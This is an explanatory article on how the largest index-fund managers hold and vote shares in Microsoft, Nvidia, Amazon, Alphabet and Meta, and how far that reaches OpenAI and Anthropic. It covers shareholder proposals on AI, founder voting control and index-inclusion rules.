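# Index-fund managers as a shareholder check on AI companies

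## Who votes the shares in an index fund, and what can shareholders decide?

An index fund holds the shares in a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, in set proportions instead of picking companies. The largest managers of index funds are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three. Their funds own shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which build advanced AI systems, finance other firms that build them, or sell the chips. The managers cast most of the votes that come with their funds' shares, so the same three firms have a say at all five companies. Company law and the items on the ballot determine how much shareholders can do about AI by voting.

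At Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December 2026 (Microsoft, *Annual Meeting*), shareholders will vote on Proposal 5, which would ask the board to publish a report on how well the company's "human rights due diligence" works. These are the checks by which Microsoft tries to prevent, detect and address customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. The proposal's text, posted online by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social-justice centre, relies heavily on one case. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's cloud held mass surveillance data on Palestinians, and Microsoft confirmed the report and ended a contract with an Israeli military unit. Microsoft's own first assessment and an outside review had earlier found no evidence of misuse.

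The lead filer of the Microsoft proposal is a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, and 55 other shareholders joined it. Together they hold a little over $300 million of Microsoft stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a campaign document for the proposal. Those shares are enough to put the proposal on the ballot but far too few to pass it. Whether it passes depends on the large holders, and many of the largest blocks belong to funds whose investors will never see the proposal.

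### From a saver's account to the ballot

Suppose a saver puts $10,000 into an S&P 500 index fund when Microsoft makes up 5% of the index. About $500 goes into Microsoft shares. The fund, not the saver, owns those shares. It is a separate legal body with its own directors or trustees, and the saver owns a slice of it. If Microsoft's share price halves, the saver loses about $250. The manager, which charges a small annual percentage of the fund's assets, loses a few cents a year in fees.

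An index fund's board normally delegates voting to the fund's manager, where a stewardship team handles it. Stewardship is what an asset manager does as a shareholder on its clients' behalf, chiefly voting and talking to companies. The team writes voting guidelines, reads each company's proxy statement (the document that sets out each ballot item and the company board's advice on it) and votes all the fund's shares. It doesn't consult the fund's investors, except under newer schemes that let them choose a voting policy for their portion.

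So the firm that votes bears very little of the gain or loss, which falls mostly on people who usually have no vote. A stock-picker who thinks Microsoft is being reckless with AI can also sell the shares, but an index fund has to keep them, apart from small departures from the index, for as long as Microsoft stays in the index. A saver who wants to drop Microsoft can sell the fund, but that means selling out of all of its roughly 500 companies.

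An owner that cannot sell its shares has good reason to care how the company will be doing in twenty years, and it can influence the company only by voting and talking. But directors know that the fund will still be a shareholder next year whatever they do, so they have less to fear from it than from a shareholder who might sell.

### What is on the ballot

Microsoft's December 2025 annual meeting is a typical example. The company's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) lists votes on the election of twelve directors, executive pay, the choice of auditor, a new share plan for staff, and six shareholder proposals. A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting, and it usually does not bind the board. Four of the six proposals had to do with AI in some way, and the board opposed all six.

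Director elections make up around 78% of the items that management puts to a vote at large and mid-sized US companies, and pay votes make up around 8%, according to *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, Stewart's study of voting records for the research firm Morningstar. Most of a stewardship team's votes are therefore on directors. Questions about AI policy appear almost entirely in shareholder proposals, where the vote has the least legal force.

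The table gives some of the results that Microsoft (2025) published after the meeting.

| Item | Votes in favour, December 2025 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Election of 12 directors | 91.53% to 99.72% | Binding, but the board can fill an empty seat |
| Executive pay | 91.94% | Advisory |
| Choice of auditor | 93.53% | Ratifies a choice already made |
| Share plan for staff | 97.07% | Binding |
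| Report on human rights due diligence | 26.34% | Advisory |
| Report on AI data usage | 13.36% | Advisory |

The last of these asked Microsoft to assess the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop and train AI, in the wording that PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* page records. (PRI is an investor network, the Principles for Responsible Investment.)

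Every item at Microsoft passes or fails by a majority of votes cast, which means more shares "for" than "against". Abstentions don't count, and neither do shares held by a broker whose client sent no instructions, except in the vote on the auditor. The due diligence proposal, the forerunner of this year's Proposal 5, drew 1.337 billion shares for and 3.738 billion against, so support was 1.337 ÷ (1.337 + 3.738), or 26.34%. That figure excludes 108 million abstentions and 1.138 billion uninstructed shares. Measured against all 7.433 billion Microsoft shares in existence, support was 18%.

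The proposal would have passed if about 1.2 billion of the "against" shares, roughly 16% of the company, had been voted for it. An order of nuns does not hold that many shares, but a few very large asset managers might together supply the votes, at least at Microsoft, where each share has one vote. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares with extra votes.

Binding votes on directors also have limits. A Microsoft director who fails to get a majority in an ordinary election is not re-elected, but stays on as a "holdover" for up to 90 days unless the director resigns or the board fills the seat sooner. The board, not shareholders, then decides whether to fill the vacancy and with whom.

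Advisory votes sometimes work. In 2021 a proposal from the investment firm Arjuna Capital for an assessment of Microsoft's workplace sexual harassment policies won 77.97% of the vote, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Touts $39.8B in Returns During Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2021). The board had no legal duty to act on it, but a report on the policies followed, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI’s risks to its business*. Few boards want to explain why they ignored three-quarters of the votes, though ignoring a quarter is much easier.

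### Why no vote can stop a training run

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute puts a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, where the statute gives the board much the same authority.

Starting, delaying or abandoning a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) is a business decision of this kind. Shareholders can ask for a pause, but they cannot order one through an ordinary vote, even with 99% in favour.

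Shareholders in a Delaware company can do little to get round the rule by changing the company's bylaws or charter. They can amend the bylaws, the company's internal rulebook, without the board's consent. But in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008) the Delaware Supreme Court held that bylaws may govern only the process by which a board decides, not the substance of business decisions. A charter amendment could limit the board's powers directly, but the board has to propose it before shareholders can vote on it. Shareholders who want an AI company to behave differently must therefore persuade its directors or replace them.

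### The levers, from mildest to strongest

1. Engagement means private talks between a shareholder and a company's directors or executives. It is cheap and leaves little public trace, and the company can ignore what it hears. It can also run in the other direction. During its 2025 fiscal year Microsoft approached investors holding over 35% of its shares to discuss its practices and the law on training AI models, and the company cited those talks in its case against the data usage proposal. A manager that reports many "engagements" on AI may have spent some of them listening to the company's side.

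2. A published voting reason puts the manager's view on record. If it comes out before the meeting, it can sway other holders. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, took a public position in June 2026, when it backed a push for Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*.

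3. A vote for a shareholder proposal adds to a public count. Even a proposal that is heading for defeat may get something out of a company. In November 2025, a month before the vote on due diligence, Microsoft told employees that it was strengthening its review of sensitive contracts before signing them, and it filed the message with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as material for the shareholder vote. Press reports and staff protests were pushing the same way, so it is hard to say how much the proposal contributed. The lever itself may not last: the SEC has proposed to scrap the federal rule behind such proposals, though Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, according to Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*.

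4. A vote against a director threatens somebody's seat. It needs no proposal from anyone, since directors at companies like Microsoft stand every year, and a manager can aim it at the chair of whichever committee oversees AI. The weakness is that a single "against" vote can mean many things unless the manager explains it. In 2025 Microsoft's least popular director, the audit committee chair Hugh Johnston, still got 91.53%.

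5. Support for a rival slate means backing other people's candidates against the board's. Only this lever can hand the board's legal authority to different people. It is also by far the most demanding, because somebody has to find candidates, meet the company's deadlines and pay for a campaign. At Microsoft the last window for outside nominations to the December 2026 election closed on 6 September. In October the board put forward its own new candidate, Stripe's co-founder John Collison, as reported by Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*. An index manager need not nominate anyone itself and can simply vote for an activist's candidates, though seeking influence over control brings heavier disclosure duties.

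The three managers mostly don't use their stronger powers. According to Stewart's figures, in the 2025 voting year they backed 98.7% of management's items at large and mid-sized US companies and 7.5% of shareholder proposals. These averages cover every subject from auditors to climate, so they provide a baseline for judging the managers' votes on AI but don't show what those votes were. They also leave out anything the managers obtained from companies in private.

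### What restraint could mean

Restraints on an AI company can range from requiring a report to requiring a halt. The mildest form is disclosure of risks. Proposal 5 at Microsoft is of this kind, and the company would not have to turn away any customers even if the board fully complied.

Proposals on board oversight go further, by making particular directors answerable for AI. In 2026 the Canadian investor group SHARE (2026), with Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA, asked Alphabet to write responsibility for AI risks into its audit committee's charter. SHARE argued that the board had left no committee clearly in charge of these risks when it removed human rights oversight from an earlier committee's remit in October 2025. That same month the board set up a Risk & Compliance Committee, which Alphabet (2026) presents as strengthening oversight. The proposal received 3.7%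 of the vote.

*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, interprets the result as shareholders' reluctance to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. The founders' majority of the votes only partly explains the low figure, because even if they voted against the proposal, support among other shareholders was probably below 10%. The proposal was to amend a committee's charter, a very modest change to a board.

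Outside testing would have independent experts examine a model, ideally before release. The closest recent proposal, recorded on PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* page, is a request for a third party to assess what more Alphabet could do about false information from generative AI. That assessment would review the company's measures, not test its models. Limits on deployment mean withholding a system from certain customers or uses, as Microsoft did when it ended the contract with the Israeli unit. Reporters brought about that decision without a shareholder majority.

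Slower development, whether through smaller training runs, longer gaps between models or an outright pause, is the most severe form and the one that is most clearly the board's decision. None of the six proposals at Microsoft in 2025 asked for it. The closest proposals come from investors worried about money. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that ask what revenue their AI products earn and what revenue would justify the hundreds of billions going into data centres. A shareholder who disliked the answer might well want less building, and so slower progress, without having considered safety.

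## How much of the big AI companies do the three managers own, and how many votes does it give them?

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold about 22% of Microsoft, 21% of Nvidia and 18% each of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. At Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon every share has one vote, so they hold the same percentage of the votes. At Alphabet and Meta they have only about 8% of the votes, because the founders own shares that carry ten votes each.

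A proposal on human rights due diligence failed at Microsoft in December 2025. For it to pass, holders of about 1.2 billion shares would have had to switch their votes, and the three managers hold 1.6 billion. At Meta, such a proposal would fail if the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, voted against it, even if every index fund in the world backed it.

### The stakes, company by company

The table covers shares in the five companies only, not stakes in labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A "c." marks an estimate.

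| Company | Manager | Shares held | % of shares | % of votes | Date of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Vanguard | 717.9m | 9.7 | 9.7 | 31 Dec 2025 |
| | BlackRock | 600.9m | 8.1 | 8.1 | c. end of 2025 |
| | State Street | 306.2m | 4.1 | 4.1 | c. end of 2025 |
| | **All three** | 1,625m | 21.9 | 21.9 | |
| Nvidia | Vanguard | 2,266.6m | 9.3 | 9.3 | 31 Dec 2025 |
| | BlackRock | c. 1,930m | 7.9 | 7.9 | 31 Mar 2026 |
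| | State Street | c. 990m | 4.1 | 4.1 | 31 Mar 2026 |
| | **All three** | c. 5,190m | 21.3 | 21.3 | |
| Amazon | Vanguard | 845.4m | 7.9 | 7.9 | 31 Dec 2025 |
| | BlackRock | 748.4m | 6.9 | 6.9 | Mid-2026 |
| | State Street | c. 390m | 3.6 | 3.6 | May 2026 |
| | **All three** | c. 1,980m | 18.4 | 18.4 | |
| Alphabet | Vanguard | 949.9m | 7.8 | 3.7 | 31 Dec 2025 |
| | BlackRock | 810.8m | 6.7 | 3.1 | 2026 (votes: 31 Dec 2025) |
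| | State Street | 412.0m | 3.4 | c. 1.6 | 2026 |
| | **All three** | 2,173m | 17.9 | c. 8.4 | |
| Meta | Vanguard | 200.0m | 7.9 | 3.6 | 31 Dec 2025 |
| | BlackRock | 171.5m | 6.8 | 3.1 | c. end of 2025 |
| | State Street | 90.8m | 3.6 | 1.6 | c. end of 2025 |
| | **All three** | 462m | 18.2 | 8.2 | |

At a share price of $429, the three managers' Microsoft stakes are worth about $700 billion. That is more than 2,000 times what the 56 shareholders behind this year's Proposal 5 own.

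Most of the Vanguard figures come from Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information* (2026), an informal list that the firm published for other investors and companies. Vanguard's Nvidia figure comes from a regulatory filing summarised in PortfolioSavvy's *VANGUARD GROUP INC* (2026). The BlackRock and State Street figures come from financial data sites. *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*, a page on Investing.com, gives their Microsoft stakes, RankRed's *Who Owns Meta in 2026?* gives their Meta stakes, and Simply Wall St gives their total Alphabet stakes, including non-voting shares. PortfolioSavvy's *Security Snapshot* gives BlackRock's voting shares in Alphabet, and Simply Wall St gives BlackRock's Amazon stake. The figures are from slightly different dates, so the totals could be off by a few tenths of a percentage point.

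The estimates are based on the dollar values of the managers' stakes. HoldingsIntel, another data service, values BlackRock's Nvidia stake at $335.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and State Street's and fund manager FMR's at $173.3 billion each. Equibles's figures imply that FMR then held about 994 million shares, which makes the price about $174 a share. Dividing the BlackRock and State Street stakes by that price gives the number of shares each held. The Amazon estimate works the same way, using Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026), which values State Street's stake at $104 billion and founder Jeff Bezos's at $255 billion. The estimate of State Street's votes at Alphabet assumes that State Street splits its holding between voting and non-voting shares much as the other two managers do.

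All these percentages slightly overstate the votes that the managers cast. They measure what US securities law calls beneficial ownership, the power to vote or sell shares regardless of who profits from them, so they include shares that a manager can sell but not vote. In the filings that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta cite, BlackRock could sell all the shares it reported but vote only about 90% of them. Vanguard's parent company reported almost no voting power, though its stewardship staff cast votes on the funds' behalf.

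### Why the companies' own tables look different

The companies' 2026 proxy statements list different numbers for these stakes and omit some holders. A US company only has to name holders it knows to have more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. State Street is below 5% at all five companies, so it isn't listed.

For larger holders, the companies rely on Schedule 13G, the short form on which passive holders of over 5% report their stakes to the SEC. (Holders who seek influence over control must file the longer Schedule 13D.) Mueller, Ising and colleagues (2026), in *New Considerations for Reporting Beneficial Ownership by The Vanguard Group*, a note for the law firm Gibson Dunn, warn that the stakes reported this way have often been out of date since a rule change in September 2024. For example, Alphabet (2026) lists BlackRock with 356.9 million Class A shares, a figure from February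 2024, but BlackRock had 442.0 million by the end of 2025, 24% more. Amazon (2026) uses a figure for BlackRock from December 2023, which is 118 million shares below the mid-2026 figure.

On 12 January 2026 Vanguard moved the management of its US funds into two subsidiaries, Vanguard Capital Management and Vanguard Portfolio Management, each with its own stewardship team. This changed who reports the funds' shares but did not change how many the funds own. In late March the parent company filed more than a thousand amendments saying it no longer beneficially owned the shares. The subsidiaries had until mid-May to file their own forms, and by then Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had published their proxy statements. So the ownership table in Meta (2026) lists two outside holders above 5%, BlackRock and FMR, and Vanguard appears only in a footnote.

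Vanguard's division into two subsidiaries changed who votes its shares. Based on holdings at 31 December 2025, Vanguard Capital Management would have held 551.8 million of the firm's Microsoft shares and Vanguard Portfolio Management 166.1 million. The split is 718.6 million to 126.7 million at Amazon, 161.8 million to 38.2 million at Meta, and 432.1 million to 96.9 million for Alphabet's Class A shares. The larger team votes between 77% and 85% of Vanguard's shares in these four companies. For Nvidia, Equibles has a more recent figure, which puts the larger subsidiary's stake at 6.4% on 30 June 2026. The two teams can vote differently, so Vanguard's 9.7% stake in Microsoft is now effectively two blocks, one of 7.4% and another of 2.2%.

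### Companies with one vote per share

The three managers hold 18% to 22% of Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, but their share of the votes cast is larger because many shareholders don't vote. Only 68% of Microsoft's shares were voted for or against the due diligence proposal, so the managers cast 32% of those votes if they voted all their shares. Vanguard and BlackRock alone could have reversed the result by switching their votes, if both had opposed the proposal. BlackRock probably can't vote a tenth of its shares, but even without those, the two had about 1.26 billion votes, which was just enough.

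In June 2026, Nvidia's shareholders voted on a proposal asking the company to replace the supermajority votes that its charter and bylaws require for some decisions with simple majorities. The board had recommended voting against it, according to Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Proxy filing summary* (2026). The proposal won by 14.59 billion votes to 2.21 billion, or 87%, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board* (2026). The three managers hold over 5 billion Nvidia shares, so at least some of those shares must have been voted in favor, unless the managers left most of them unvoted. The vote was advisory and concerned shareholders' rights, on which big investors tend to agree. But it shows that a proposal can win a majority despite the board's opposition at a company without a controlling founder.

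The same shareholders have two stronger powers. Under the rules in NVIDIA (2026), a sitting director who gets more votes against than for in an ordinary election must offer to resign, and the board must publish its decision on the offer within 90 days. Holders of 15% of the shares who have owned them for at least a year can also demand a special meeting. None of the three managers holds 15% alone. Vanguard and BlackRock together hold about 17%, but a joint demand for a meeting would be hard to reconcile with their status as passive holders.

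Amazon also has a powerful founder, but he does not control the company. Bezos votes 8.8% of the shares, including 68 million that he can vote but not sell. That is more than any one of the managers has, but less than half of what the three have together. Amazon's shares carry one vote each, so Bezos needs other shareholders' support to win a contested vote.

### Ten votes for a founder's share

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, meaning some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. Meta's Class A shares, which the public buys, have one vote each. Its Class B shares have ten, and Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of them. On 1 April 2026 there were 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares, with 5,620 million votes in total. Zuckerberg had 13.5% of all the shares and 60.8% of the votes.

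Alphabet has three classes of shares. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. In April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, a combined 52.7%. (Glass Lewis gives 52.9% for the June meeting.) Class C shares have no votes and make up 45% of the company. Index funds buy them because they are in the index. Of Vanguard's 950 million Alphabet shares, 421 million are Class C.

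Alphabet also pays its staff in Class C shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, points out that each new share slightly reduces everybody's percentage of the company but leaves the founders' percentage of the votes unchanged. The founders' control would weaken if they sold or converted Class B shares, which would then become ordinary Class A shares.

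If every Meta shareholder except Zuckerberg voted for a proposal, it would get about 2,201 million votes. Zuckerberg's 3,419 million votes would defeat it, and the result would be 39% in favour. At Alphabet, the same kind of vote would reach about 47%. Those totals include the managers' 8% of the votes, so the managers cannot change the result however they vote.

Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of Alphabet's votes alone. If they disagreed about AI, outside shareholders would decide the matter, and the three managers' votes could affect the result. At Meta, Zuckerberg has a majority by himself, so the outcome would change only if he changed his mind.

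Founder control removes the outside check from shareholders, whether they would have pushed for more caution or less. It doesn't necessarily make a company less careful, because a founder who wanted to delay a model for safety reasons could ignore shareholders who complained about lost revenue.

### Taking the founders' votes out of the count

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet keep asking for equal votes. The 2026 proposal at Meta asked the board to adopt a plan for one vote per share and suggested phasing out the Class B privileges within about seven years, according to PRI's page *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The proposal received 26.5% of the votes, and a similar one at Alphabet received 31.2%.

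These figures say little about what other shareholders think, because the founders' votes swamp them. A simple correction goes some way to fixing this. Let *s* be the reported support and *f* the founders' share of the votes. If the founders vote against, every vote in favour comes from somebody else. If turnout is equal, everybody else casts a fraction 1 − *f* of the votes. Support among the other shareholders is then

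*s* ÷ (1 − *f*)

At Meta this gives 26.5 ÷ 39.2, or 68%. At Alphabet it gives 31.2 ÷ 47.1, or 66%.

Both results are too low because founders can be expected to vote all their shares, while many other holders don't vote. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 1,312.7 million votes for equal voting and 3,647.7 million against. Subtracting Zuckerberg's 3,418.9 million votes from those against leaves 228.8 million, so support among everybody else was 1,312.7 ÷ (1,312.7 + 228.8), or 85%. Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes in existence but 69% of the votes cast, and *f* should be the share of votes cast.

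The 85% is an inference, since Meta doesn't publish results by share class. It is close to the 84% outside support in 2024 that the filers of an earlier version of the proposal calculated, according to PRI.

At Alphabet, the proposal received 3,847 million votes for and 8,503 million against. Without the founders' 7,480 million votes, support was 79%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives 96%, but that figure requires more assumptions. It excludes all the Class B votes, including those of other insiders such as the director John Doerr, and assumes that all of them were cast against the proposal.

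| 2026 proposal | Reported support | Corrected, equal turnout | Corrected, actual votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% | 79% |
| Equal votes, Meta | 26.5% | 68% | 85% |
| Annual vote on executive pay, Meta | 27.1% | 69% | 87% |
| Publish results by share class, Meta | 20.1% | 51% | 65% |

The best-supported AI proposal at Meta's 2026 meeting, for a report on the data used to train AI, got 10.2%, or about a third of the votes other than Zuckerberg's. Some secondary accounts wrongly describe a vote of about 27% at that meeting as a vote on AI governance. The company's filing shows that the only two items near 27% were the ones on equal votes and executive pay.

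For items that the board supports, the correction instead subtracts the founders' votes from the "for" side. John Elkann, a Meta director, kept his seat in 2026 with 82.7% of the vote. Without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming they went to the board's nominees, Elkann had 691 million votes in favour and 859 million withheld, or 45% support. He and the other three members of the committee that handles pay and board nominations had the lowest support of any directors on the ballot. At Alphabet, executive pay passed with 80.75%, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that only 40.7% of the votes outside Class B were in favour. Support this low would be very unusual at Microsoft, where every director got at least 91.53% in December 2025, but it did not change the outcome at Meta or Alphabet.

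The three managers can't all have opposed the equal-voting proposal at Meta. They held 462 million shares, around 30% of the outside votes cast, and only about 229 million votes other than Zuckerberg's went against it. A majority in favor would only have been a request. Equal voting needs a charter amendment, and Zuckerberg holds most of the votes on that too.

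## Does their ownership reach OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier labs?

Index-fund savers own part of each of the best-known American frontier labs, the organisations that train the most capable AI models, but the fund managers have much less voting influence over the labs than this ownership suggests. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are parts of Alphabet and Meta, listed companies that their founders control. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but they don't choose those labs' directors. Anthropic's own shares have traded since November 2026, but its founders can outvote everyone who buys them.

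| Lab | How an index fund owns it, December 2026 | Who elects the directors in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Through Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders (the founders have 52.7% of the votes) |
| Meta's AI division | Through Meta | Meta's shareholders (Zuckerberg has 60.8%) |
| xAI | Through SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders (Elon Musk's shares carry extra votes) |
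| OpenAI | Through Microsoft's stake | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Anthropic | Through Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes, and directly since listing | A trust elects four of seven, and shareholders elect three (the founders have 50.1% of that vote) |

### Labs inside listed companies

Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, and the managers' shares of the votes there, 18% and 22%, count in full. But both companies are better known for renting computing power to other labs than for their own models, so there is probably less frontier research to restrain where the managers' votes are strongest.

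Musk's lab xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors. ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026) reported that SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 7 July. Funds that track the index had to buy SpaceX shares, which gave them a stake in xAI.

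### Owning a lab at one remove

A manager's indirect stake in a lab is its percentage of the listed company multiplied by the listed company's percentage of the lab. Vanguard held 9.7% of Microsoft at the end of 2025, and Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27% when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Vanguard's clients therefore indirectly owned about 2.6% of OpenAI. That percentage is probably lower now because OpenAI has since raised more money from other investors.

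After Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to prospectus figures reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Vanguard's 7.9% of Amazon gives it 1.2% of Anthropic, and its 7.8% of Alphabet gives it another 1.0%. Through these two companies, all three managers together hold about 5.1% of Anthropic, worth $56 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

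Index-fund managers' shares in Amazon and Google don't give them a vote at Anthropic. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which have no votes on ordinary matters, and even if they did, Amazon and Google executives would cast them. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI doesn't let it pick directors either.

Contracts may give the big companies more influence over Anthropic than their shares do. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the suppliers also have a say in when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that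 any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

An index-fund manager could therefore ask Amazon's board to attach safety conditions to the computing power Amazon rents out, but that would mean asking Amazon to risk one of its best investments. Lichtenberg notes that Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, and that Anthropic accounted for most of the gain.

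### Who elects the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic?

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the for-profit company. The foundation's board chooses its own members, so investors have no vote on who sits on either board.

OpenAI took a first step towards selling shares to the public in June 2026, when it sent the SEC confidential paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The company said then that a listing "may be a while", and in early December the newsletter commentator Parekh still treated it as a prospect for 2027 in *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (2026). Because the filing is confidential, outsiders can't yet tell what votes public shareholders would get, or whether the foundation would keep the right to appoint the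 whole board.

Anthropic is further along, as its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the offering at $93.5 billion. The company also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft now owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

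| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared out | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
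| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects four of the seven directors, one of them subject to a further approval, and the general vote fills the other three seats. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. In late October 2026, four of the five trustee positions were filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

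If the three managers eventually owned 20% of the Class A shares, about the same percentage they own of Microsoft and Nvidia, they would have about 10% of the general vote, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. The founders' single share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that their votes would generally not change any result. A shareholder proposal that the founders opposed would get less than 49.9%, because the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares.

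The public's votes would decide the outcome in two situations. First, if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Second, the share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Index-fund managers could then have real influence over three seats. They still couldn't influence the other four, because the trust's share has no expiry date.

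Anthropic's trustees don't gain when the company grows faster, whereas Meta's founder holds most of the votes and has a fortune that depends on the share price. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. Popular AI (2026) says in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it leaves decisions about safety and acceptable uses to a small group. If that group became reckless, outside shareholders could do very little about it.

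### When index funds have to buy

A listed lab enters an index fund when the index provider adds it to the index the fund tracks. Providers have rules on how long a company must have traded, how many of its shares the public can buy and, in some cases, how it distributes votes among shareholders. Several changed or reconsidered their rules in 2026 because of the expected listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI.

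The S&P 500, the most important index for the three managers' US funds, considers a newly listed company only after it has traded for at least 12 months and been profitable over the past year. In April 2026 S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed cutting the wait to six months and exempting very large companies from its minimum "free float", the portion of a company's shares that ordinary investors can trade. It dropped both proposals on 4 June after consulting investors and others in the market. SpaceX therefore can't join before June 2027, or Anthropic before November 2027, and either could wait longer if it isn't profitable.

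The minimum float is 10%. Anthropic's IPO put 1.127 billion shares on the market, about 8% of the total. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares made up 14.6% of the company before the underwriters took up their extra shares, which implies a total of about 13.4 billion including those extra shares. The 8% should rise as staff and early investors become free to sell. Float also affects how much a fund buys, because S&P weights companies by the value of their tradable shares. If investors can trade only a tenth of a $1 trillion company, S&P weights it as a $100 billion company.

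Unlike the operator of the S&P 500, Nasdaq announced a faster route into its Nasdaq-100 index for very large newly listed companies in March 2026, according to Veiga's *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs* (2026). Parekh gives the wait as 15 trading days. SpaceX used this route in July, and Anthropic will join on 21 December under the same rules, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

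More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100. They will buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares, according to market estimates in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion. At the offer price, $6 billion would buy about half a percent of the company and $12 billion about one percent. Both amounts are far below the $56 billion that the three managers' clients already hold through Amazon and Alphabet.

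Few of the new votes will go to BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, because about $4.5 billion of the $6 billion comes from a single fund, Invesco QQQ, which Invesco manages. The three managers will get most of their direct stakes through funds that follow broader indices, some of which may admit a company well before the S&P 500 does. For example, S&P's own total-market indices accept a company with less than 10% of its shares tradable if those shares are worth enough. Anthropic should pass that test easily after selling $93.5 billion of stock.

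Unequal voting rights no longer keep a company out of the S&P 500. S&P refused to add companies with more than one class of shares from 2017 until April 2023. In 2025, 41% of US IPOs had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

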